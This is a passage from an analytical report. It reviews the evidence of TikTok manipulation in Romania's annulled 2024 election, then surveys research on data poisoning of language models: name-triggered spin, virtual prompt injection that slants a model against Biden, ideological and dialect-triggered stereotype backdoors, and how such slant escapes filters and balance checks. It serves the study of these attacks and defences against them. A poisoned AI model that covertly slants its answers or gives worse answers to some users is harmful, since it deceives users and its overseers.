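| 68 | 2 | The Social Democratic Party | December 17 |
| 27,217 | about 70,800 | Mainly the AUR party, and Georgescu to a smaller extent | 4,453 on December 17, the rest on January 7 |

The last network operated from Turkey. It was about the size of the one the SRI described, but TikTok did not say they were the same. TikTok concluded that somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to post comments about the Romanian elections, but could not identify the buyer. The network mainly promoted AUR, the party of Simion, who was running against Georgescu in November, so it seems unlikely that it was meant to help Georgescu win. It may have been meant to influence the parliamentary election on December 1.

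The accounts had about three followers each, but they could still have affected recommendations. An account needs no followers to comment on someone else's video, and a comment can count as a sign of interest whoever leaves it. It would be more useful to know how many comments the network posted before November 24, and under which videos, but TikTok's updates don't include this information.

The evidence about money is firmer. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. TikTok confirmed to the authorities that one user, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 to accounts involved in promoting Georgescu between October 24 and November 24. The SRI put Peșchir's total donations on TikTok at more than a million euros, without giving a breakdown. It also reported that a South African company had offered influencers €1,000 each to distribute a video.

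Other offers went through FameUp, a marketplace where influencers find paid work. Catalina Goanta, who studies influencers at Utrecht University, told Context in *How Călin Georgescu's TikTok presence rocked the Romanian election* that the organisation behind one such offer was "completely nowhere to be found".

Some of Georgescu's views and new followers were a result of his victory, so they can't have caused it. DFRLab counted 1.4 billion views for his twelve most popular hashtags, in a country of 19 million people, and reported that his account's followers grew by 2,541% in November. But DFRLab began its investigation in late November, after he had become the most talked-about person in Romania, and its count included viewers abroad. Romanians and others searched Google for his name nearly two million times on election night alone.

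DFRLab also examined the history of several randomly chosen videos. Shares and other interactions rose in regular pulses, and likes sometimes rose without a matching rise in views. DFRLab considers this a sign of automation, which is plausible. But the data came from an outside analytics service, which could have produced some of the regularity by updating its counts at fixed intervals. Running the same analysis on rival candidates' videos would help rule that out.

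### When each party noticed

Almost everyone noticed the suspicious TikTok activity supporting Georgescu after the vote. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, searched TikTok by hand on November 27 and found 66 suspicious accounts that used his image or logo, according to its report *Manufactured Support* (2024). TikTok had removed 19 of them by the next day. At least 22 of the 66 were created on November 27 or 28, so at least a third could not have influenced the first round. But the group had warned TikTok about accounts of this kind five times since May, during other European campaigns, and it reasonably asks why a company with TikTok's resources had not looked for them before the election.

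In a letter dated November 27, TikTok (2024) initially said that it had found no evidence of foreign influence or of a covert influence operation around the presidential election in the preceding weeks. Two days later, it took down the network of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu, a TikTok executive told the European Parliament (ABC News, *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers*). It announced the first part of the Turkish network eighteen days after the takedown, and the rest three weeks after that.

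TikTok may have had much earlier warning. The SRI claims that it first reported a campaign promoting Georgescu in 2020 and concluded in 2021 that the activity was suspicious. The note gives no details, so it is unclear whether that activity was related to the 2024 campaign.

On November 20, shortly before the vote, the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu posts that lacked the code Romanian law requires on campaign material. TikTok replied on November 22 that it had blocked the posts inside Romania. The SRI later found that campaign content was still visible there on election day. On November 28, the Supreme Council for National Defense made the first official statement about a candidate's "massive exposure" on TikTok (Bâlă, 2024, *Supreme Council for National Defense*). The SRI said the network became fully active on November 11 but did not say when its own officers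 noticed it.

Several factors likely explain the delay. The organisers coordinated on Telegram, where TikTok's systems for spotting groups of accounts would not detect it. The volunteers were real people using their own phones and connections, and they had instructions to make each video look different. The bought accounts posted short comments and had no audience that would attract attention. According to the SRI, TikTok also classed many of the supporters' political posts as entertainment, so its limits on political content did not apply to them. Until mid-November, the candidate was polling at 1%, so journalists and researchers had little reason to investigate.

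The misclassification could explain Georgescu's visibility even without fake engagement. The SRI complained that TikTok filtered other candidates' posts heavily while his supporters' posts circulated freely. TikTok replied that it had classed every presidential candidate's account as political. Both statements can be true, because the SRI was describing posts by supporters. A campaign that relied on supporters' accounts would have gained most from this difference in treatment.

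### Manipulation, party money and genuine support

People who believe the campaign decided the result point first to its timing. Georgescu, who had no party and no declared budget, went from the margins to first place in the same few weeks that the TikTok activity surged. Television appearances or a party organisation would normally explain such a rise, but neither was prominent in his case. RFE/RL's summary of the declassified documents described his rise from 1% to 22% as artificial.

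The polls are weak evidence for that argument, though. The last ones before the vote had Georgescu at 10.6%, less than half his actual share. Either a very large number of people chose him in the final three days, or the polls had undercounted his supporters. If they had undercounted them all along, his support grew more slowly than the published figures suggest.

The rerun supports the view that many Romanians wanted a candidate like Georgescu. Simion won 41%, almost twice Georgescu's share, after months of public attention to fake accounts. EDMO (2025), a European network that monitors disinformation, reports that Simion took 66.78% of the 284,334 run-off votes cast by Romanians in Italy. But the annulment angered many voters and may have increased Simion's support, and Democracy Reporting International found 323 suspicious accounts in the five weeks before the rerun (*323 murky accounts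 and one denied candidacy*). The large far-right vote in May 2025 also doesn't explain why so many far-right voters chose Georgescu in November 2024, when Simion was also running.

Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet cited by Goanta and colleagues, reported that a TikTok campaign paid for by the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate, had ended up supporting Georgescu. In at least one undisclosed campaign, influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, so posts paid for by one politician could benefit another.

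*The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, goes further, asserting that another Romanian party funded the alleged Russian campaign and treating the annulment as part of a European effort to censor populists. It relies on TikTok's statement to the European Commission on December 7, 2024, that the company had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of a network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. TikTok made that statement before it disclosed the Turkish network, which promoted Georgescu to some extent. The party's payments also don't account for Peșchir's $381,000. The Commission dismissed the allegations as "pure nonsense", according to *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* (Nuttall, 2026).

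The critics have a stronger case about Russia. The SRI's note on the TikTok campaign identifies no Russian payment or order, though it mentions a network affiliated with the Russian outlet Sputnik that targeted users in Romania and Moldova. DFRLab, which has little sympathy for Georgescu, wrote in December 2024 that nobody had found ties to Russian-affiliated groups, and that the intelligence agencies had given no concrete evidence for some of their main allegations. EPDE's *Inauthentic political behavior on TikTok* (2025), a policy brief on Romanian campaigns, describes networks of inauthentic accounts as a domestic industry that serves several candidates, and TikTok's list of networks supports that description.

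Whether the court was right to annul the vote depends only partly on whether the campaign changed the result. Hidden funding and unlabelled political advertising can break electoral law even if they don't change any votes, and a court may decide that breaches on this scale make an election unfair. But cancelling a round in which millions of people voted is a drastic remedy, and the judges acted within two days of the documents' release, on claims that outsiders could not check. The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request to suspend the decision, but because it ruled only on an interim measure, it didn't settle whether the evidence was good enough.

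### Why the effect is so hard to prove

To show that manipulation changed the result, an investigator would have to establish that the fake activity took place, that it caused TikTok to show Georgescu to more people, and that enough of those people voted for him because of it. The public evidence for the first claim is reasonably good, but there is little for the other two.

Fake interactions can lead to real ones, so counting only the fake ones can understate their effect. Suppose someone buys 500 likes for a new video, TikTok responds by showing it to 20,000 more users, and 1,000 of them like it. An auditor who later deletes the bought likes will still find 1,000 genuine ones and may conclude that the video would have been popular anyway. The auditor can just as easily overestimate the effect of bought likes, which may have no effect if the seller delivers them after the video has already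 spread. To avoid both errors, the auditor needs to know the order of events and what the recommender would have done without the purchase.

Before the May 2025 rerun, the campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok's feed by opening new accounts and recording what they were shown. The accounts received up to three times as much far-right content as other political material, according to *Romania tiktok* (Stuer, 2025), a statement from a liberal group in the European Parliament. *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (Brussels Signal, 2025) reported TikTok's objection that this was a one-time test with three accounts and no controls. Those objections are fair, and the test also took place about six months after the annulled vote.

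Researchers can't sample old TikTok feeds, and results from one period may not hold in the next. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of the platform are hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time. Even a sound test showing a far-right tilt would not reveal its cause. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found a partisan tilt in another country's election, but such a tilt could come from users' preferences, the way the recommender works or manipulation.

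TikTok holds records that could distinguish between these explanations. Goanta and colleagues compared the data researchers would need to study the Romanian case with the data they can get. TikTok's research interface returns at most the top 1,000 comments on a video, and the company doesn't explain what "top" means. Users can download and donate their viewing histories, but these mix videos from the recommended feed with videos that friends sent. Researchers can't get any data on recommendations, moderation decisions, or the ages, interests and other traits that TikTok infers about its users.

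Researchers would most need a timed log of each interaction with Georgescu videos before November 24 that marks the accounts TikTok later judged to be fake or paid. They would also need to know how often TikTok showed each video, to whom, and whether through the feed, a search or a shared link. TikTok could then replay the period without the suspect interactions, using the version of the recommender that was running at the time, and compare the results. The replay would be an estimate, since nobody knows exactly how real users would have reacted to a different feed, but it would be far better than the evidence available now. It wouldn't show how anyone voted, so researchers would also have to combine exposure records with surveys, or compare places where similar voters saw different amounts of the campaign.

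### The Digital Services Act and the open cases

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request such data if their research concerns "systemic risks" in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, which passes approved requests to the platform, and the platform can ask for changes. Goanta and colleagues point out that researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what the platform keeps.

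The same law makes very large platforms responsible for manipulation by others. Article 34 requires them to assess risks to elections, including those from the design of their recommender systems and from inauthentic use of the service, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to prepare, even if nobody proves that an attack succeeded. If the Commission rules against TikTok over Romania, that would not necessarily mean that fake accounts changed the election result.

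On December 5, 2024, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on election risks for national elections between November 24, 2024 and March 31, 2025. It opened formal proceedings on December 17. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* lists two subjects: coordinated or automated manipulation of the recommender, and TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok took account of regional and linguistic conditions in national elections.

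The case was still open in October 2026, nearly two years later. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that month that officials had needed to analyse Romania's classified documents before opening it, and that they were still requesting a large amount of information from TikTok. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), which reported his remarks, gives the maximum fine as 6% of worldwide turnover. In February, Regnier had called TikTok "extremely cooperative". In September, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its results, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

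On November 6, 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's recommender in a separate investigation. The findings concern the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed keeps serving a user more of the same kind of material. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) describes this as the first time the Commission has considered that a social platform's recommender may breach the Act.

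Romanian organised-crime prosecutors opened a case on the campaign in December 2024, and police arrested Peșchir in March 2025. Prosecutors had begun a criminal investigation of Georgescu in February 2025. European Interest reported that the allegations included false statements about campaign funding, incitement against the constitutional order and support for fascist groups. Georgescu denied wrongdoing and was still under investigation in August 2025, according to DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025).

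## Changing a chatbot's tone on one topic

Unlike the investigators in Romania, researchers who study language models can compare a poisoned system with an otherwise identical clean one. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Yan and colleagues made Alpaca's answers about Joe Biden more negative. The idea of slanting a model's output only when a particular name comes up is about two years older.

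### Slant triggered by a name

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) studied models that summarise, translate or continue a text. Most planted triggers known at the time made a model give a wrong output, such as a false label for a picture, that anyone checking it could spot. But a news article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can produce a flattering one whenever a certain company appears and still summarise the article correctly. The paper calls this "spinning".

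They assumed an attacker who controls the training. While the summariser trains, a second model rates the tone of its summaries, and training reduces a combined error (the loss):

loss = αA + (1 − α)B + (1/c)[αC + (1 − α)D]

A is the error in summaries of ordinary articles, and B is the amount by which summaries of articles with the trigger miss the desired tone. C keeps the summaries accurate when the trigger is present. D pushes the tone the other way when the trigger is absent, to keep the slant out of other summaries. The constants α and c set the balance between these terms. The rating model takes words as input, but a summariser in training produces only a probability for each possible word, so the researchers gave the rating model a blend of all the words, weighted by those probabilities.

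The share of positive summaries of BBC articles rose from 41.2% to 65.3% with the arbitrary word "Bolshevik" as the trigger. A standard score for overlap with human summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. On a larger collection from 38 publishers, however, the share of positive summaries rose by just 2.5 points. Some of the slant was crude. One summary described a lion that had escaped from a South African park as "a badass lion".

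Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw an obstacle to doing the same thing through data alone. An attacker would need to add many slanted summaries to the training set, but software that could write them was what the attacker was trying to build. Their solution was to have a spun model write the examples for the next one, an early method similar to passing on bias through distillation. By 2023 the obstacle had gone, because anyone could ask a commercial chatbot for slanted text.

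In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a method they named AutoPoison to make models mention a brand. They took 52,000 instruction tuning examples and replaced the answers in 1% to 10% of them with answers that mentioned McDonald's. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the new answers in response to a request added to each original question. The researchers then deleted the request, leaving only the question and the new answer. The models they trained on this data brought up McDonald's on unrelated subjects. One put it first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. Standard measures of fluency hardly changed, and any single answer might pass as an odd choice of example. But AutoPoison has no trigger, so the brand can appear on any subject, and a tester who read a few hundred answers would probably notice.

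### An instruction that nobody types

Yan and colleagues combined spinning's narrow trigger with AutoPoison's easily produced data and called the result virtual prompt injection. A prompt is an instruction to a model, and this one is virtual because nobody types it when the model is in use.

The attacker chooses two things. One is a trigger scenario, the set Xₜ of all user inputs that fit a description such as "discussing Joe Biden". The other is a virtual prompt p, for example an instruction to describe Biden negatively. For any user input x, the attacker wants the poisoned model M to behave as follows:

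- If x is in Xₜ, M(x) is a response to x with p added.
- Otherwise, M(x) is a response to x alone.

To make the poisoned examples, the researchers had ChatGPT write varied questions about the topic. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had also written Alpaca's original training answers, then answered each question with the hidden instruction attached. The researchers removed the instruction and paired each plain question with its slanted answer. The examples contain no commands and no rules about Biden, so a person who looked through them would find ordinary questions with somewhat unfair answers.

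Training on those answers also changes how the model answers questions outside the set, because training favours adjustments that help with many examples at once over memorising each answer. The slanted examples vary in the form of the question and the content of the answer, and share little besides a subject and a tone. Making unflattering statements about Biden more likely improves the fit to all of them, but it affects other answers too. Yan and colleagues checked for this wider effect by testing only on questions whose wording differed substantially from the training questions.

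Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) show this generalisation more clearly in *PoisonForge*. In one of their tests, ten poisoned examples of creative writing mentioned seven different years between them. Models trained on these examples used an average of 39 different years in their own writing, and 82% of the years they mentioned were not in the poisoned examples. The models had learned something like "mention a year". With names of people, they mostly repeated two or three names they had seen. A model seems to generalise well from very few examples when they point to a category it already represents neatly, and poorly when they don't.

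Tone towards a famous person is presumably easy for a model to learn. For comparison, Yan and colleagues tried to make the model insert one fixed, harmless line into any Python code it wrote. That had no effect until the poisoned examples made up 0.5% of the training data, ten times the lowest rate that changed the model's tone on Biden.

The slanted examples also had few others about Biden to offset them. Only seven of Alpaca's original examples mentioned him, so the 52 slanted ones made up nearly nine in ten of the examples about him. When the researchers instead applied the same hidden instruction to randomly chosen Alpaca questions, as AutoPoison does, 520 examples made only 10.5% of the answers about Biden negative. Most of those questions had nothing to do with Biden, so their answers contained almost no slant to learn from.

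### How far the tone moved

The main experiments used the version of Alpaca with 7 billion parameters, or weights. Yan and colleagues asked the poisoned models and the clean one the same 200 questions on each topic. They also had GPT-4 rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

With 26 slanted examples, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%. It was about 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 520. Most of the effect came from the first few dozen examples, and doubling the number from 520 to 1,040 added nothing. The researchers attribute the ceiling to test questions that a hostile response would have answered poorly, because they asked for a plain fact, such as which president Biden had served under, or for his achievements.

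The table gives the results with 520 slanted examples. The first three numeric columns show the share of answers with the intended tone. "Teacher" is text-davinci-003 with the hidden instruction added openly to each question. The last column is an estimate calculated from the sizes of the filtered training datasets that Yan and colleagues report.

| Intended tone | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Teacher | Quality on the topic, clean to poisoned | Slanted examples left after filtering |
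|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative on Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44% | 7.3 to 5.3 | about 14 |
| Negative on OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 76.5% | 7.0 to 4.4 | about 3 |
| Negative on abortion | 10% | 32% | 34% | 7.4 to 6.4 | about 64 |
| Positive on Biden | 82.5% | 93% | 98% | 7.3 to 6.6 | about 106 |
| Positive on OpenAI | 82% | 97% | 97.5% | 7.0 to 6.0 | about 12 |
| Positive on abortion | 35.5% | 73% | 83.5% | 7.4 to 6.7 | about 83 |

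Training changed Alpaca's tone more than an explicit instruction did. When the researchers added the negative instruction to each question, the clean model gave negative answers to 11% of the Biden questions, 21% of the OpenAI questions and 25.5% of the abortion questions. Alpaca is a small model that follows instructions poorly, but it can learn from examples to imitate a larger model that follows them well.

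OpenAI was the easiest topic to turn negative and abortion the hardest, probably because the teacher model wrote milder examples about abortion. Even when openly told to be negative, the teacher was negative in only 34% of its answers about abortion, compared with 76.5% for OpenAI. The poisoned model, Alpaca, came within five points of its teacher on all three topics, so it probably copied the abortion examples about as faithfully as the others. Yan and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which is plausible but less simple: people have argued about abortion for decades, so the model had seen a great deal of text on it in pretraining, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject. Positive examples moved Alpaca's answers on abortion by 37.5 points, so the topic is not hard to steer in general.

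Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether obscure subjects are easier to slant. Shu and colleagues tried several brands and a web link, and found that an invented brand had the largest effect. Sun and colleagues found the opposite, that models took up words more readily if they were common on the web. But they compared only four words or phrases, which also differed in kind: "1997", "birds", "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson". Both experiments also counted mentions, and getting a model to mention something may be quite different from changing its tone about it.

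### What a tester would and wouldn't see

On 218 general questions covering 29 skills, the model poisoned against Biden had an average quality score of 5.0, compared with 5.1 for the clean model. Scores fell more on the slanted topics, from 7.3 to 5.3 on questions about Biden and from 7.0 to 4.4 on questions about OpenAI. The teacher's score on Biden fell by a similar amount, from 7.8 to 5.7, when it followed the hidden instruction openly, so the drop seems to come from the biased content rather than from damage to the model. GPT-4 marked the biased answers down, but Yan and colleagues read some of them and judged that people would find the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

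Asking about neighbouring topics would not have helped much. The researchers asked the model poisoned against Biden about nine other people. The share of negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and the shares for the other eight changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The largest spillover from any of the three topics was from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind. Negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%, a shift small enough to be partly chance.

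Checking for political balance by comparing answers about Biden and Donald Trump would have misled a tester who had only the poisoned model. Its answers were negative 44.5% of the time for Biden and 36% for Trump, which looks roughly even-handed. The clean model would have looked far more biased, with 0% for Biden and 35.5% for Trump.

### Filtering, dilution and asking for fairness

The most successful defence removed poor examples before training. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each example from 0 to 5 and kept only the highly rated ones. Slanted answers tend to score badly because they respond to an instruction that was removed from the example, so they fit the remaining question less well. Filtering reduced the negative slant on Biden and OpenAI and the positive slant on OpenAI to about the level of a clean model, but some slant remained in the other three cases.

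The filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples. Losing so much ordinary data may be acceptable, since Yan and colleagues point to other research in which small, high-quality datasets produced good models. A bigger weakness is that the filter detects bad answers, not biased ones. It removed nearly all the hostile examples about OpenAI, which were the worst answers in the experiment. But it kept about 20% of the flattering examples about Biden, compared with about 18% of the ordinary examples, so the Biden examples' share of the data rose from 1% to 1.14%. An attacker who wrote good slanted answers could expect many of them to pass.

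Adding fair examples on the same topic also reduced the slant. With 260 slanted examples, 44.5% of the answers about Biden were negative, the same share as with 520. Adding 260 fair examples about him cut the share to 21.5%. With 520 fair ones, twice the number of slanted examples, 13% of the answers were still negative. This defence is practical only for subjects that a developer thinks of in advance. A developer can easily collect more Python exercises, but can't cover every politician, company and dispute that someone might want to slant.

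When every question included a request for an accurate and unbiased answer, the poisoned model's answers stayed almost as slanted. The request worked better on GPT-3.5, a more capable model that the researchers poisoned through OpenAI's paid training service. It reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but the unpoisoned version gave only 0.5%. To use this defense, a developer would have to suspect a problem or add the request to every conversation as a precaution.

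Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test for finished models that needs no access to the training data. It checks whether a model treats text differently when a name from a prepared list appears in it. Like the fair examples, the test depends on a good list. Presidents and large companies are easy to list, but a new product or a local candidate might be left out.

### Slant that spreads to other topics

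The slant on Biden did not spread to other topics, but political ideology did in experiments at the University of Southern California. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) collected about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including immigration, race and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each one, without naming a political side. The researchers then trained models on answers from one side about one subject and tested them on all six. They scored each model as the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning).

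The slant spread widely to topics outside the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. The researchers had removed training questions that touched on any of the other subjects, so the spread did not come from slanted training answers about those subjects. The models also shifted in the same directions on the Political Compass test, a set of 62 questions written by people.

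A likely reason is that opinions on these subjects go together in the text that models learn from. A writer with a conservative view of immigration is more likely than average to have a conservative view of guns, so training a model to write like that person on one subject makes that person's views on the others more probable. A hostile tone towards one company or politician carries less information about the author. Even slant on abortion did not spread in the earlier experiment, where negative answers about gun control fell by half a point and those about immigration policies rose by 1.4 points. But Yan and colleagues measured only tone, so they could have missed a change in political direction.

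The most often repeated claim from this work is that 100 examples are enough. *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024), the university's own account, mentions "as little as 100 examples". In it, Kristina Lerman, one of the researchers, warns that parties, activists and companies could exploit this. The number is correct, but in that test the 100 examples were the entire training set, so the poisoning rate was 100%. The effect also varied. With 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, the score of Meta's Llama 2 on immigration moved from near neutral to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning answers hardly moved it.

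A more realistic test mixed 1,000 partisan examples with the 52,000 from Alpaca. The partisan examples made up about 2% of the mix and still shifted the model substantially. The Alpaca examples alone had moved it somewhat to the left. The prompts may have exaggerated the shifts. According to a template in the paper's appendix, each question came with a request for an answer that reflects a distinct political ideology, whether right, left or neutral. That tests which side a model picks when asked to take one, and the same model might answer an ordinary question more cautiously.

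### Larger and newer models

The basic finding from Alpaca, a small model from 2023, has held up on several newer and far more capable models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (between 25 and 100) were hostile answers about Biden in the style of a Fox News personality. The slanted examples represent accidental bias, as when a company wants a neutral news editor but collects its articles carelessly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum bias score on new questions about Biden, and GPT-3.5 also became significantly biased. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the trained version of GPT-4o mini but allowed the other three.

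This test was easier than the one with Alpaca in one respect. At least 98% of the training data was text from books, so the hostile answers were the only examples of answering a question. Alpaca had tens of thousands of fair answers on other subjects, and including such answers here might have weakened the effect.

Results are mixed on whether larger models are easier to slant. Yan and colleagues found little difference between versions of Alpaca with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. To test larger models, they used LoRA, which takes less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Negative answers about Biden rose from 33% with 7 billion parameters to 40.5% with 65 billion, and negative answers about abortion rose from 16% to 28%. Bowen and colleagues found a similar trend across 24 open models with between 1.5 billion and 72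 billion parameters, but it was statistically significant only in the fourth and fifth passes through the training data. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, the larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues say the smallest Gemma 2 model may simply be unusually easy to influence.

In other experiments, model size made little or no consistent difference. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied preference learning, a form of post-training in which a model sees two answers to a question and learns to favour the one people preferred. They altered 3% of the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration, and added a short stock sentence to the matching questions as a trigger. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised the share of answers containing the planted word by less than 1 percentage point in the least affected of 21 models and by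 82 points in the most affected. Larger models were more affected in some families and less in others. The effect could also vary widely by subject within the same model. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, mentions of Trump rose by 86 points and mentions of Tesla by fewer than 6.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate and fitted a formula to the results. For Tesla and Llama 3 it was log f = 143.37r − 7.41, where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.06% of answers with no poisoning, 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, and 4.5% at a rate of 3%. Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the mentions by about four, so almost all of the increase comes at the higher rates. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour.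 For tone on Biden, however, most of the effect came from the first 0.1%. The amount of poisoned data needed to change a model's behaviour evidently depends on the kind of slant and the stage of training.

Sun and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests, published in May 2026, on 12 open models with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. The trigger was a type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the slant was a planted word or kind of word, such as a country. The planted material appeared in 38.8% of poems on average across all models and variants of the attack. With the variant that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12. On other tasks the material appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers, and scores on three standard tests of ability changed by only 1 point on average. Newer models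 can therefore also show a strong effect on one kind of request and normal results elsewhere. Model size had no significant effect. Requiring five mentions in each poisoned example instead of one roughly doubled the effect, and asking for longer pieces weakened it. Again, none of the ordinary examples involved the targeted task, so the slanted examples had no competition.

Sun and colleagues got nearly all their results with LoRA. When they retrained all of a model's weights instead, the average success rate was only 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poisoned signal in fewer numbers, but they also trained the full models with a learning rate one tenth as high, so each example changed the weights much less. Full training had the larger effect in the Alpaca results. With 520 slanted examples, full training of the 7-billion-parameter version produced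 44.5% negative answers about Biden, and LoRA produced 33%. A developer shouldn't rely on full training for protection until someone has compared the two methods with equally thorough training.

Some of the original findings have not yet been tested on newer models. Bowen and colleagues tested changes in tone only when slanted examples made up at least 0.5% of the data, and they concede that someone who plants slant in web pages for pretraining would control a far smaller share. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues tried the quality filter that worked for Alpaca. That filter might work less well now, because it removes only badly written answers and the chatbots that write slanted examples have improved.

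## Planting stereotypes in language models

In the experiments on tone, users triggered the slant by bringing up a subject. The way a person writes can also be a trigger, one the person can hardly avoid. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tried to make models give stereotyped answers to people who write in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. Later work suggests that a model can pick up a stereotype even from training text that never mentions the group concerned.

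### Dialect as a trigger

Abbas and colleagues paired prompts in the dialect with answers that expressed one of ten stereotypes about Black Americans, for example that they are criminal, lazy, or athletic but not intellectual. None of the answers contained a racial slur. The researchers added between 4 and 200 of these pairs to two sets of ordinary instruction tuning data, one with about 4,000 examples and the other with 15,000. They then gave each trained model prompts in the dialect and in standard English, and scored the answers with Detoxify, a program that estimates how abusive a text is. The scores appear to run from 0 to 100.

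One result fits their claim very well. With 200 poisoned examples in about 4,000, the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 35.07 on dialect prompts and 4.47 on standard English. The clean model scored 5.30 and 0.80. The results for other models and other amounts of poison are much less consistent, as the table shows.

| Poisoned examples | Size of training set | Llama 1B, dialect | Llama 1B, standard | Llama 3B, dialect | Llama 3B, standard | Mistral 7B, dialect | Mistral 7B, standard |
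|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| 50 | about 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | about 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 6.3 |
| 200 | about 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.0 | 0.5 |

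Four of the six poisoned versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama were less toxic on dialect prompts than the clean version. With the larger training set, the model scored 16.58 with 50 poisoned examples and 2.43 with 200. Abbas and colleagues suggest that complex interactions between model size and the trigger could explain the drop, but chance is a simpler explanation. Every percentage they give for stereotyped answers is an even number, as a test of 50 answers would produce. If the toxicity test was equally small, one extremely abusive answer could add two points to a model's average.

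The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. With 200 poisoned examples in the larger training set, the smaller Llama scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4. All the models were also small by current standards. The best evidence for the attack is in the paper's appendix, where the model from the French company Mistral scores steadily higher on dialect prompts as the number of poisoned examples increases, in both training sets. Even there, the trigger was unreliable. With 40 poisoned examples, toxicity rose almost as much on standard English as on the dialect.

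These scores are from the first version of the paper, in July 2025, which described answers to standard English as largely unaffected. The October revision adds a Southern dialect and reports that the effect is most consistent for African American Vernacular English. It calls standard English "comparatively lower yet not immune", which describes the numbers better.

Poisoning also made the models comply with harmful requests, although the researchers had not written this behavior into the data. When asked for racist or otherwise harmful text, the clean models refused, but the poisoned ones produced racial slurs, often on the first attempt. Abbas and colleagues infer that the training had weakened the models' safeguards in general and allowed associations learned in pretraining to appear in their output.

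*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, independently supports the idea that a model can treat dialect as a trigger. Its author used a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, which initially behaved almost equally well in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and standard English. The author then trained it on about 7,000 medical questions, half in AAVE with harmful advice and half in standard English with sound advice. On new questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers to AAVE as clearly worse, although a few questions in standard English also drew harmful answers. Half the training data was poisoned, ten times the highest rate Abbas and colleagues used, and the test measured harmful behaviour in general rather than stereotypes. The experiment therefore shows that the trigger can work in a somewhat larger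 model, but not that a few dozen examples would be enough.

### Polite answers that contain a stereotype

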